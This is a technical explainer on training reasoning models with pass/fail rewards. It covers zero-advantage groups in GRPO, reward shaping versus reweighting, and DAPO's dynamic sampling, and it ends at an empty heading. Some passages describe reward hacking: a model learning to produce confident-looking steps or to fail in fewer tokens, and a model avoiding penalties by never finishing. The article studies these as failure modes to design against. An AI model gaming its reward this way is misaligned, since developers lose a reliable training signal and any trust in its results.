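# Training reasoning models on problems they rarely solve, without reward shaping

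## Why a problem the model never solves teaches it nothing

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains language models on tasks whose results a computer can check, mostly mathematics and programming. The model attempts a problem several times, a verifier (a program or model) marks each attempt right or wrong, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the right ones more likely. Developers use this method to build reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025, is a well-known example.

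If every attempt at a problem fails, all the attempts get the same mark, so the algorithm has nothing to compare and the model learns nothing from the problem. One remedy is to add rewards, such as partial credit for a promising attempt, but a model can learn to collect these without getting better at the task. Researchers have therefore also looked for remedies that leave the pass/fail mark unchanged. Some remedies discard the uninformative problems or sample more attempts, while others change how much each attempt counts, train on easier problems, reveal part of a solution or mix in expert solutions. What each remedy can achieve depends on the arithmetic of a single training step.

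### From marks to an update

A rollout is one complete attempt at a problem, sampled from the model. For a mathematics problem, it consists of the working and the final answer. The outcome reward is 1 if the final result is correct and 0 otherwise, and the verifier usually ignores the working. A lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as a sound derivation, while gibberish and a derivation with a slip in its last line both get 0.

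The model writes a rollout by drawing one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time from a probability distribution. Multiplying the probabilities of these tokens gives the probability of the whole rollout, and calculus gives the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make that rollout more likely. A policy-gradient algorithm ("policy" is the field's term for a model that chooses actions) computes this direction for every rollout, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. A positive weight makes a rollout more likely, a negative weight makes it less likely, and a rollout with a weight of zero adds nothing to the sum.

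This weight is the advantage. Older algorithms such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) compute it with the help of a second network, which estimates how much reward to expect. Researchers at DeepSeek dropped the second network in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where they introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. GRPO samples a group of G rollouts for the same problem and measures each reward against the others:

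Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the G rewards. Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced a common variant, Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by σ and uses Aᵢ = rᵢ − μ.

In a group of eight attempts with one success, the mean reward is 0.125. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the success gets an advantage of +0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. The standard deviation is 0.33, so dividing by it gives +2.65 and −0.38. If all eight attempts fail, every reward is 0 and so is the mean, which makes every advantage 0. Eight successes also give advantages of 0, because each reward equals the mean of 1. Changing the reward values doesn't help. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, scores a failure as −1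 instead of 0, but eight failures then have a mean of −1, so their advantages are still 0.

With the division, the formula for such a group gives 0/0, and *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) treats the advantage there as undefined. Programmers avoid this by adding a small constant to the denominator, like the "stability term" in the version of GRPO in *MedLoc-R1* (2026), a paper on locating findings in medical images. The advantage is then zero, so a group whose rollouts all score the same, a zero-advantage group, contributes no gradient under either formula. Some versions of GRPO also penalise the model for drifting away from a reference model, and *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that this penalty, the KL term, still produces a gradient. But that gradient only pulls the model back towards the reference model and carries no information about how to solve the problem.

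Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, condense all this into an identity. Suppose that k of the G rollouts are correct, and let Δ be the average direction of the correct rollouts minus the average direction of the incorrect ones. The GRPO update for the problem is then exactly

σ · Δ, with σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

and without the division it is σ² · Δ. (The identity assumes 0/1 rewards and the first update after sampling, and it leaves the KL term aside.) The factor σ is largest when the group splits evenly and zero when the group is unanimous.

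The identity also shows that the division reduces the disadvantage of hard problems but doesn't reverse it. If Δ is equally long in both cases, a group with one success in eight moves the model 66% as far as an evenly split group with the division, and 44% as far without it. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* criticises the division for giving extra weight to very easy and very hard questions, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes nearly decided groups as the ones that dominate. This is true of the lone success, which has an advantage of 2.65 compared with 1 for each success in an evenly split group, but not of the group as a whole. A group with no successes doesn't move the model at all, with or without the division.

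*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proved, before GRPO existed, that the gradient can vanish even without a group comparison. For a single input, the expected gradient is the average over all the rollouts the model could produce. Its length is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the reward raised to the power 2/3, where the constant depends on the network and the length of the output. If nearly all rollouts earn the same reward, the expected gradient is therefore close to zero, even if that reward is low. The same holds for PPO, at least at the start of each iteration, when the model has not yet moved away from the version that produced the rollouts. On a hard problem, then, a finite group will probably contain no success, and even unlimited sampling would give only a small gradient. In the simplest model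 that Bay and Yearick use, each problem has one adjustable number, and the slope of the success rate with respect to that number is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one rollout is correct. The slope is 0.25 for a problem the model solves half the time and about 0.01 for a problem it solves once in a hundred attempts.

Failed rollouts can still differ from one another. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes a group of eight failures on a task where the model could run code. Four rollouts used their full 8,192-token budget without calling the code interpreter, and a fifth broke off after one failed call. The other three used the interpreter until they reached the eight-turn limit and ended with a program that had a design flaw. A teacher could give useful feedback on each attempt, but the outcome reward is 0 for all eight, so the update is zero.

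### How often a group contains no success

The success rate p belongs to a problem and a model together, and it changes as the model learns. If the rollouts are independent, a group of G contains no success with probability (1 − p)^G. For some success rates and group sizes this gives:

| Success rate p | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
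| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 94% |

Eight rollouts per problem is a common group size, though DAPO sampled 16 and DeepSeekMath sampled 64. If one rollout in a hundred is correct (p = 1%), a group of eight has no success 92% of the time, and a group of 64 has none slightly more than half the time. Training with groups of eight will therefore usually pass over the problem, even though the model can sometimes solve it.

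The pass@k of a problem is the probability that at least one of k independent rollouts is correct. If each rollout is correct with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 1%, pass@1 is 1%, pass@8 is 8% and pass@64 is 47%. Researchers use pass@k to measure how well a model does with several tries and to decide whether a problem is within its reach. For example, *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) calls a problem hard if its estimated pass@k stays near zero for a sufficiently large k.

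### Four situations behind the same marks

The training algorithm never observes p, the model's probability of solving a problem. With eight rollouts, it observes one of nine results, from 0/8 to 8/8, as *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) notes. A result of 0/8 can come from a problem the model occasionally solves, one it has no realistic chance of solving, or one nobody could solve because it is marked incorrectly. These three kinds of problem need different treatment, and all of them need to be separated from problems the model always solves.

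A rarely solved problem has a small but positive success probability p, so the model produces correct rollouts, but not in most groups. When the formula divides by the standard deviation, a rare correct rollout gets a large advantage. Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, notes that this advantage scales as √((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero. In a group of G rollouts, it can be at most √(G − 1), or about 2.65 for eight rollouts and 7.9 for 64. Without the division, the advantage cannot exceed 1.

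For other problems, the model finds no solution within the allotted samples. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) defines a problem as N-unsolvable for a given model if N independent rollouts contain no correct one. With N = 64, this applied to 147 of 2,000 competition problems for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, and most of these problems gave no learning signal throughout training. An N-unsolvable problem can still have p above zero. By the table above, a model with p = 1% on a problem fails all 64 attempts more than half the time. Qu and colleagues also warn that a tight token limit cuts off long solutions and makes easy problems look hard, and they allowed rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens when they picked their own hard problems.

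The label is also provisional, because updates on other problems change the model. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) counts problems moving both from no success to some success and back across ten consecutive training steps of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same 1,024 problems. Such movement seems to be rare among really hard problems. When Qu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct at length on their hard set, only about 6% of the problems began to yield any reward.

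Some problems are impossible or mislabelled because the reference answer is wrong, the statement lacks a condition, or the verifier does not recognise a correct answer in an unusual form. DAPO tries to prevent the last of these by rewriting problems so that every answer is an integer, which is easy to check. On a mislabelled problem, the success rate may be near zero for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. The best outcome is that every rollout fails, so the group produces no update and only computing time is lost. If a rollout does match a wrong reference answer, it is the only success in its group, and the update reinforces an error with the large weight described above.

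Researchers disagree about how much harm wrong labels do in general. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports measurable losses when 20–30% of labels are wrong and finds no safe level. In the experiments of *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), training with up to 30% wrong labels gave test performance close to that of clean training in most settings. A measurable loss can still leave performance close to that of clean training, so part of the disagreement may be one of emphasis.

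Problems that the model always, or almost always, solves also produce zero-advantage groups. When p = 95%, about two thirds of groups of eight are unanimous, according to *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, and each takes as much computation to generate as a useful group. The DAPO developers saw the number of always-solved problems grow steadily during training, which is one reason their system discards unanimous groups and draws new problems. These groups waste computing time but little else, since the model can already solve the problems. A statistic on zero-advantage groups that combines always-solved and failed problems is therefore a poor measure of how much a model is failing to learn.

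Bay and Yearick give figures for Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with published results of 64 attempts each by Llama-3.1-8B. The model never solved 4.0% of the problems and always solved 7.2%. Yet with groups of eight attempts, 44% of the problems would yield no gradient at a given step, mostly because of problems the model solves almost never or almost always. With groups of 64, the share is 17%. Bay and Yearick assume that the 11.2% of problems that were never or always solved would yield no gradient at any group size, but 64 attempts can't establish this, because some of the never-solved problems are presumably just rarely solved.

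### How common all-failed problems are

The share of failures is much larger on harder collections. Qu and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B-Instruct on DAPO-MATH-17K, a set of about 17,000 competition-style problems from the DAPO project that many later experiments use. The model solved fewer than half of the problems at least once in 32 attempts. They limited each rollout to 16,000 tokens, half of what they allowed when selecting their hard problems, so truncation may account for some of the failures. Still, a developer who trains this model on this collection should expect a large part of it to contribute nothing at first. Beliaev reports a similar result on the hardest part of DeepMath-103K, where ordinary GRPO solves only about 35% of the problems with 16 attempts.

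These figures are hard to compare with the 7% in *Unlocking the Unsolvable* or the 4% in Big-Math. The rate of unsolved problems depends on the model, the problem collection and the number of attempts, and all three differ.

*Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a training method called AERO, presents evidence that problems whose rollouts all fail matter for the final result. In the paper's training runs with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, more than 35% of the problems had no correct rollout. At that rate, a developer has to sample about 1.5 times as many problems to fill a batch with ones that have at least one success. Zhang, Han and colleagues also compared a stronger and a weaker variant of GRPO at a series of checkpoints, and found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of all-failed problems and test performance.

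The correlation is striking, but performance here means one variant's score divided by the better of the two variants' scores at the same checkpoint. It therefore measures which variant was ahead and by how much, not how good either model was. All-failed groups may hold a model back, as Zhang and colleagues suppose, but a model that is better for any other reason will also fail fewer problems completely. The correlation fits their explanation, but it would probably look much the same if the effect were weak.

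### What denser rewards offer

The most direct way to deal with a group of identical marks is to make them differ, which a shaping term can do. A shaping term is a reward that a developer adds to the outcome reward, or substitutes for it, to guide learning. It might give partial credit for passing some of a program's tests, or a score for each step of a proof. DeepSeekMath tried scoring each step, on the grounds that a single reward at the end might not be enough for complex mathematics. With a shaping term, the eight failures on the coding task above could receive eight different scores. The standard deviation would then no longer be zero, and the model could learn from a problem it has never solved.

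The drawback of shaping is that in an all-failed group, the shaping term alone decides which failures the model should imitate, because the outcome reward is constant and cancels when the algorithm subtracts the mean. If the term rewards something that usually accompanies progress but can occur without it, such as confident-looking steps, the model may learn to produce those steps without making progress. This is reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way that defeats its purpose. It is a familiar problem with learned reward models, and DAPO gives it as the reason for using a plain check of the final answer. A shaping term thus has the most influence on problems where there is no correct rollout to offset it, which is the main reason researchers try to get a success into the group and leave the reward unchanged.

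## What counts as reward shaping and what does not

It is not always obvious whether a method changes the reward. Some papers use the word "shaping" for changes that do not affect the verifier's scores, and one mathematical result seems to imply that any change of weights is also a change of reward.

A developer can change four things about training: the reward each rollout gets, the problems and where the model starts on them, the number and source of rollouts for each problem, and the weight of each rollout in the update. Reward shaping is a change to the reward. A useful test is whether the method can favour one failed rollout over another on the same problem, which partial credit can do and the outcome reward can't.

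### Added rewards that leave the best policy alone

Some added rewards are provably safe in one respect. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which rewards a developer can add without changing the best behaviour. Their setting is a Markov decision process, in which an agent in state s takes an action a, moves to a state s′ and receives a reward. For a language model, the state is the problem plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. A discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, unless γ is 1. The theorem allows any added reward of the form

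F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where the potential Φ is any function that gives each state a number. Every policy that is optimal with F is then also optimal without it, and the reverse holds too.

The reason is easiest to see when γ = 1. An agent that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on collects Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), and so on. The intermediate terms cancel, leaving the potential of the last state minus that of the first. In this case, the theorem assumes that every attempt ends in the same final state, whose potential one can set to 0. All routes from s₀ therefore earn the same extra reward, −Φ(s₀). Klassen (2016) adds in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that this shift applies to every policy, so near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

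Klassen illustrates the danger of rewards that are not potential-based with a bicycle that loses 1 point for every move and gains 100 for reaching its goal. If a developer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal, one move forward and one move back earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, so riding back and forth forever earns more than arriving. Randløv and Alstrøm met this problem in 1998, when their simulated cyclist rode in circles around the starting point. A potential-based reward would also subtract 3 points for each move away from the goal, so moving forward and back would lose 2 points, as it did before the developer added a reward.

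Developers usually don't take partial credit back this way. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh give a chess example in which a win earns 1 and captures earn bonuses: 0.1 for a pawn, 0.2 for a bishop and 0.5 for a queen. A draw after capturing the queen, both bishops and two pawns then earns 1.1, more than a quick win without captures. Similarly, a program that passes seven of ten tests might earn 0.7, with nothing subtracted later. To satisfy the theorem, the developer would have to subtract the 0.7 when the attempt ends.

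GRPO scores each rollout by its total reward, and all the rollouts in a group start from the same problem. A potential-based term therefore adds the same constant to every total, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group mean. Such a term can help an algorithm that assigns credit to individual steps, but the theorem can't cover an added reward that changes the totals to give a training signal to a group in which every rollout failed.

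That doesn't make it harmful. Ng and colleagues proved their condition necessary only in the sense that, without further assumptions about the task, other added rewards may produce worse policies. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the transformations that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. If a success earns 1 and a failure at most 0.5, for example, always solving the problem is still the best policy, even though the partial credit is not potential-based. But even when the best policy is guaranteed to stay the same, we know little about what the model will learn on the way to it. If the model almost never solves the problem, the easiest way for it to earn more may be to collect partial credit.

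### Changing where training starts

A developer can choose other problems, or let the model start partway through a solution, instead of changing the reward. The model still receives a reward only for a correct result.

If the model stored a separate policy for every state, like a lookup table, changing where training starts would not change the best action in any state. The best action depends on what can happen afterwards, not on how often training begins there. The starting points would only affect how soon the model finds that action.

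A language model uses the same parameters for every problem, so it may have to trade success on one problem against success on another. Suppose that training could end with either of two versions of a model:

| | Success on problem 1 | Success on problem 2 | Average with equal shares | Average if problem 2 appears twice as often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 95% | 1% | 48% | 32.3% |
| Version B | 85% | 10% | 47.5% | 35% |

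When the problems are shown equally often, version A earns slightly more reward. If the developer shows problem 2 twice as often, version B earns more. Changing the mix of problems isn't reward shaping, because the verifier stays the same and neither version earns anything for a failure, but it can change which version is preferred.

### What dividing by the standard deviation maximises

Changing the weights can shift the same balance. The most familiar example is GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, and Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, independently worked out what it maximises.

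Let π(y) be the probability that the model produces rollout y. The success rate p is the sum of π(y) over all correct rollouts. In a very large group, the mean reward is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). The expected update is then the average, over the model's rollouts, of

(r − p) / √(p(1 − p)) · ∇log π(y)

where r is the reward and ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. The p that the formula subtracts from r has no effect on this average. The probabilities of all rollouts always sum to 1, so the average of ∇log π(y) is zero. That leaves the average of r · ∇log π(y). Since π(y) · ∇log π(y) equals ∇π(y), and r is 1 for correct rollouts and 0 for the rest, this average is the sum of ∇π(y) over the correct rollouts, which is ∇p. The expected update is therefore

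∇p / √(p(1 − p)).

By the chain rule, the gradient of a function f(p) is f′(p) · ∇p. The update is therefore the gradient of 2·arcsin(√p), because the derivative of that function with respect to p is 1/√(p(1 − p)). To check, the derivative of arcsin(u) is 1/√(1 − u²), which is 1/√(1 − p) when u = √p. Multiplying by 2 and by the derivative of √p, which is 1/(2√p), gives 1/√(p(1 − p)). Without the division, the update would be ∇p and the objective would be p.

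The result assumes pass/fail rewards, a large group and one update per batch, without the KL term or clipping, which limits how far an update can move the model. Under these assumptions, GRPO multiplies ∇p by 10 for a problem the model solves 1% of the time and by 2 for one it solves half the time, a ratio of five. Davis and Recht also give an exact formula for finite groups, which yields smaller ratios of about 1.4 for groups of eight and 3.4 for groups of 64. So in small groups the division favours hard problems much less than the arcsine implies. Since ∇p also tends to be small on hard problems, a larger multiplier doesn't necessarily mean a larger update.

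### Why this is not reward shaping

Thrampoulidis and colleagues call 2·arcsin(√p) a "surrogate reward" and show how to convert weights into such rewards and back. If every set of weights corresponds to some reward, changing the weights might seem no different from reward shaping.

Using 2·arcsin(√p) as the objective doesn't count as reward shaping, because no verifier could assign that value to a rollout. It depends on the model's success rate p on a problem, not on the contents of a particular rollout. Within a group, all the correct rollouts still share one weight and all the failures share another, so the model gains nothing by replacing one kind of failure with another. The function also increases with p, so a higher success rate on a problem is always better. Davis and Recht point out that if there were only one question, maximizing any increasing function of p would be the same problem.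 A model able to answer every question perfectly would also reach the same optimum under all of these functions.

The choice matters when doing better on one problem means doing worse on another. In the example above, the arcsine totals are 2.89 for version A and 2.99 for version B, so when the problems are shown equally often, GRPO's objective favours B, while plain success favours A. Showing problem 2 more often had the same effect. Thrampoulidis and colleagues find a similar match in the reasoning model Kimi 1.5. Its developers sampled problems in proportion to their failure rate, which corresponds to multiplying GRPO's advantages by that rate.

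Some weights do change the goal. Thrampoulidis and colleagues consider adding λ·H(p) to the arcsine objective, where H(p) is the entropy of the pass/fail result, a measure of uncertainty that is largest at p = 50%. For λ up to about 1.5, the total is still highest at p = 1. With a large enough λ, the maximum moves below 1, so the model scores highest by failing some of the time. The objective still favours no particular failure, but it is no longer highest where the verifier's average reward is highest.

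The argument also depends on pass/fail marks. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training models to forecast events, analyses graded scores whose spread depends on which outcome occurs. Dividing by that spread gives some outcomes more weight than others and changes the forecast the model is trained towards. Dividing by the spread can therefore be harmless with pass/fail marks but distort the goal when a developer adds graded terms to the reward.

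It is less clear whether these weights make much difference in practice. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any transformation to the plain success rate, and find the effects hard to predict when there are many questions. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for the logarithm of p, which gives hard problems much more weight and, unlike the arcsine, doesn't raise the weight again on very easy ones. Its method, MaxRL, divides advantages by the group's mean reward instead of the standard deviation. This approximates the logarithm more closely as the group grows, so sampling more rollouts changes the objective as well as reducing noise. After 1,000 training steps on two Qwen3 models, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on four mathematics benchmarks. In a maze task with a tiny model, MaxRL with 16 rollouts per maze did better than GRPO with 128.

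*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found little difference between such variants when training a one-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The standard version reached 52.6% accuracy, and Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs. But these runs lasted only 80 steps, and the paper notes that every variant was still changing. In MaxRL's own GSM8K experiment, GRPO led at first and MaxRL overtook it only after about 30 passes through the data. The two results are compatible, and a short run is a poor test of an objective meant to help with problems the model rarely solves.

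Dropping the division also shrinks the advantages. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that they shrink by up to tenfold in groups of 64 to 128 with one success. Comparisons with and without the division may therefore partly measure the size of the updates, not just the balance between problems.

None of these weights can produce an update from a group in which every attempt fails. *Where Groups Split* (2026) proves this for every advantage of the form c(rᵢ − μ) where c is the same for the whole group, and MaxRL also makes no update from such a group.

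### Cases near the boundary

The length penalty in *DAPO* is reward shaping, and the paper calls it that. The penalty is zero for rollouts of up to 16,384 tokens, then grows linearly to −1 at 20,480 tokens. It is added to a correctness reward of 1 or −1, so a correct rollout of 18,432 tokens earns 0.5 and a failed one of the same length earns −1.5. A short failure can therefore score higher than a long one. In a group where every rollout failed, this difference would be the only signal, and the model would learn to fail in fewer tokens. *DAPO* avoids this through dynamic sampling, which discards groups whose rollouts are all correct or all incorrect, even if their total rewards differ. The length penalty can still change how much each rollout counts in a mixed group, but it is never the only signal.

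DAPO also tests excluding cut-off rollouts from the update, because a penalty can punish sound reasoning for being long. This changes a rollout's weight, not its reward, but it still treats failures differently. A rollout that finishes with a wrong answer gets a negative advantage, while a cut-off one gets zero weight, much as if it had earned the group's average reward. In principle, a model could avoid the negative advantage by never finishing. Excluding cut-off rollouts is reasonable if their results are considered unknown, but it is closer to reward shaping than it looks.

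A penalty for failed rollouts is not reward shaping if every rollout in an all-failed group gets the same negative weight, −c. With groups of G rollouts, Davis and Recht's formula gives an expected update of c(1 − p)^(G − 1) · ∇p. The factor in front of ∇p is positive for any p below 1, so the penalty still pushes towards a higher success rate. The factor also has the same form as the weights used in methods for maximising pass@k. The penalty becomes shaping if its size depends on what each failure contains, such as its length or how confident it sounds, because the model can then reduce the penalty by failing differently, without solving the problem more often. This is true whether the programmer enters the varying penalty as a reward or as an advantage.

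In LUFFY, a method that mixes expert solutions into training, "policy shaping" means giving more weight to tokens in the expert solution to which the model assigns low probability. The verifier's marks stay the same. This isn't reward shaping, but the arcsine argument doesn't cover it, because that argument applies to weights that depend only on the marks in a group, and LUFFY's weights differ from token to token. Thrampoulidis and colleagues leave open whether token-level weights can be described as a transformed reward.

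The table applies the same test to the methods discussed here and to the main remedies for problems a model rarely solves.

| Method | What it changes | Does it favour some failures over others on the same problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Partial credit or step scores | Reward | Yes |
| Potential-based term | Reward | Not in the total for a rollout |
| DAPO's length penalty | Reward | Yes, shorter ones |
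| Graded penalties for failures | Reward, even if entered as a weight | Yes |
| Equal penalty for all failures | Weight | No |
| Leaving out cut-off rollouts | Weight | Yes, cut-off ones over finished ones |
| Dividing by the standard deviation, MaxRL, pass@k weights | Weight | No |
| Dynamic sampling | Problems and sampling | No |
| More rollouts on hard problems | Sampling | No |
| Easier problems | Problems | No |
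| Hints | Starting points | No |
| Expert solutions | Sampling, and in LUFFY also token weights | Not through the reward |

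## Discarding problems whose attempts all score the same

*DAPO*'s dynamic sampling keeps zero-advantage groups out of the update by discarding them and trying other problems, but it can't produce a correct rollout on a problem the model fails.

### How dynamic sampling works

In *DAPO*'s main experiment, a full batch has 512 problems with 16 rollouts each. A training step runs as follows:

1. The system draws a batch of problems and samples 16 rollouts for each.
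2. The verifier marks every rollout.
3. The system drops every problem whose rollouts are all correct or all wrong, and puts the others in a buffer.
4. If the buffer isn't full, the system returns to step 1 with new problems. Once it is full, the system computes the advantages and updates the model.

Without the filter, groups whose attempts all score the same would take up places in the batch. If half of the 512 groups were like this, the update would average 256 useful groups with 256 zeros, which would make it smaller and noisier.

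If the problems are very hard, the loop can run for a long time, so developers limit it. The settings in NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL*, a guide to the company's training library, allow at most ten batches of 1,536 problems. A single update could still use 245,760 rollouts. In *RETOOLSQL*, Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026) trained a 31-billion-parameter model to write database queries and drew 12 times as many problems as they needed. Typically, only 1 to 15 of 192 groups contained both successes and failures, because the model tended to solve a problem in all 16 attempts or in none. They left the remaining places in the batch empty.

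### What it adds to accuracy, and what it costs

*DAPO* (March 2025) tested dynamic sampling on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. The base model Qwen2.5-32B scored 30% after training with ordinary GRPO. Four other changes, including the length penalty, raised this to 42%, and dynamic sampling then raised it to 50%, the largest gain of the five. But the developers added the changes one after another and reported only one score for each stage. The 8-point gain therefore combines the effect of adding dynamic sampling to the other four changes with any difference that two runs would have shown anyway.

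Later results are less impressive. The *Recipe* page in the documentation for verl, the software library on which DAPO runs, lists reproductions that reached 52% with dynamic sampling and 50% without it, a difference of less than one problem out of 30. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found no gain in accuracy with groups of eight. Its explanation, that the filter may remove the correct rollouts and leave the bad ones, doesn't fit DAPO's rule, which keeps or drops each group as a whole.

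Papers also disagree about how much dynamic sampling slows training. According to *DAPO*, total training time hardly changes, because the system has to wait for the longest rollouts in any case and the model needs fewer updates. *MR-IQA-2* (2026), a paper on training models to judge image quality, reports slightly better results with dynamic sampling, but 1.87 times as many rollouts and about 40% more time per pass through the data. Its developers went back to GRPO because they couldn't spare the extra time. Only about 16% of their GRPO groups had been unanimous, and replacing those should take only about 1.2 times as many rollouts. The rest of the increase may come from generating extra rollouts in large blocks. Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, add that published comparisons usually count updates, while the number of sampling rounds may be several times higher.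 A graph of accuracy against updates therefore understates how many rollouts dynamic sampling needs.

### The price of seeing both results

Xu and Ding calculate how many rollouts it takes, on average, to see both a success and a failure on one problem. An event with probability p takes 1/p attempts on average. The first rollout is a success with probability p, and the model then needs another 1/(1 − p) rollouts on average to produce a failure. With probability 1 − p, the first rollout is a failure, and a success takes another 1/p. The expected total is

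1 + p/(1 − p) + (1 − p)/p = 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1.

This describes a system that keeps sampling the same problem, although Xu and Ding present it as the compute that dynamic sampling needs. DAPO's dynamic sampling draws a fixed group for one problem and then moves on to another. *AdaC-GRPO* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for that case. If all the problems have the same success rate p, a group of G rollouts has mixed results with probability q = 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G, so the system needs G/q rollouts on average for each group it keeps.

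| Success rate p | Sampling one problem until both results appear | Groups of 8, discarding unanimous ones | Groups of 16, discarding unanimous ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 8 | 16 |
| 10% | 10 | 14 | 20 |
| 1% | 100 | 104 | 108 |

For hard problems, all three columns approach 1/p, because the model has to produce a success and rearranging the rollouts doesn't make one more likely. Real collections contain problems of many difficulties, so the average number of rollouts needed is much lower. Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups for Big-Math are unanimous, and at that rate, discarding them requires about 1.8 times as many rollouts. Dynamic sampling is practical because it fills most of the batch with problems that are easier than the ones it discards.

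### Why the discarded problems stay unsolved

Discarding a problem whose attempts all failed makes room in the batch for another, but the model still learns nothing from the discarded problem. It may get better at that problem anyway if what it learns from other problems carries over.

Li and colleagues measured how few usable groups a filter leaves when nearly every rollout fails. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that can read images, on pictures of Sudoku puzzles with 4×4, 6×6 and 9×9 grids. A rollout counted as a success only if the whole grid was right. The reward also included a bonus for correct formatting, which they ignored when counting groups whose rollouts all succeeded or all failed. After fine-tuning on 300 worked solutions, the model attempted 1,024 of the 9×9 puzzles 16 times each. With groups of eight, dynamic sampling would have discarded 99.7% of the groups, all of them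 because every rollout was wrong. At that rate, it takes about 2,700 rollouts to get one usable group. In the two hardest of the four difficulty levels, no group had mixed results.

Larger groups reduced the discard rate only slightly, from 99.9% with groups of four to 99.4% with groups of 16. The share of usable groups rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, but each group took four times as many rollouts.

Li and colleagues repeated the test on a copy of the model that had first trained on the smaller grids. This copy solved the 9×9 puzzles in 31.5% of attempts. Its discard rate was 64.3% with four rollouts per puzzle, 54.7% with eight, and 43.0% with 16. More sampling helped this model because it already had a reasonable chance of success.

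The paper's labels for the two models, "DAPO" and "AdaC-GRPO", are misleading because the first had not yet done any reinforcement learning. The test shows what practice on easier puzzles achieves, but it doesn't compare two ways of filtering. The full training runs are more informative for that comparison. On the 9×9 test puzzles, GRPO reached 3.9%, DAPO 8.6% and the curriculum 21.9%, while DAPO and the curriculum were about equal on the smaller grids. So dynamic sampling helped somewhat with the large puzzles, but only at the two easier levels. The DAPO result comes from a single run. When Li and colleagues rewarded partly correct grids in the same curriculum, the model solved none of the 9×9 puzzles, so partial credit was no substitute for the curriculum's easier puzzles.

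The database experiment supports the same conclusion. Reinforcement learning with dynamic sampling raised the accuracy of Kakkar and colleagues' model on new questions from 71.2% to 73.7%, but pass@16 rose only from 76.9% to 77.2%. The model became more reliable on questions it could already sometimes answer, but it learned to answer hardly any others. The reward included partial credit, so this isn't a clean test of the outcome reward, though the filter depended only on whether the query returned the right result.

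### Predicting difficulty before sampling

Dynamic sampling can filter out a useless group only after generating it. Before sampling rollouts, DEPO, the method in *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), uses BERT, a small language model, to estimate from each problem's text how often the model in training would solve it. BERT is trained on the results of the training rollouts. Its early estimates are poor, so DEPO doesn't filter for the first 100 steps. After that, it samples rollouts only for problems with an estimated success rate between 20% and 80%, which excludes about 41% of the candidates.

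Zhao and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Average accuracy | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.9% | 528 |
| DAPO | 39.8% | 905 |
| DEPO | 39.4% | 530 |
| DAPO with DEPO's filter in place of dynamic sampling | 40.3% | 530 |

Generating the rollouts for one step took 192 seconds with DAPO and 103 with DEPO. The last row suggests that a developer can get the benefits of DAPO without spending compute on rollouts that are discarded. But the paper doesn't test DAPO without a filter, so we can't tell how much either filter contributes to the accuracy. With a model of 7 billion parameters, DEPO beat GRPO by only 0.3 points when trained on the same problems, and by 0.8 and 1.5 points when trained on two other collections. Zhao and colleagues attribute the smaller gain on the first collection to its having fewer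 problems that were far too easy or too hard for the larger model.

### Replacing the group with a running estimate

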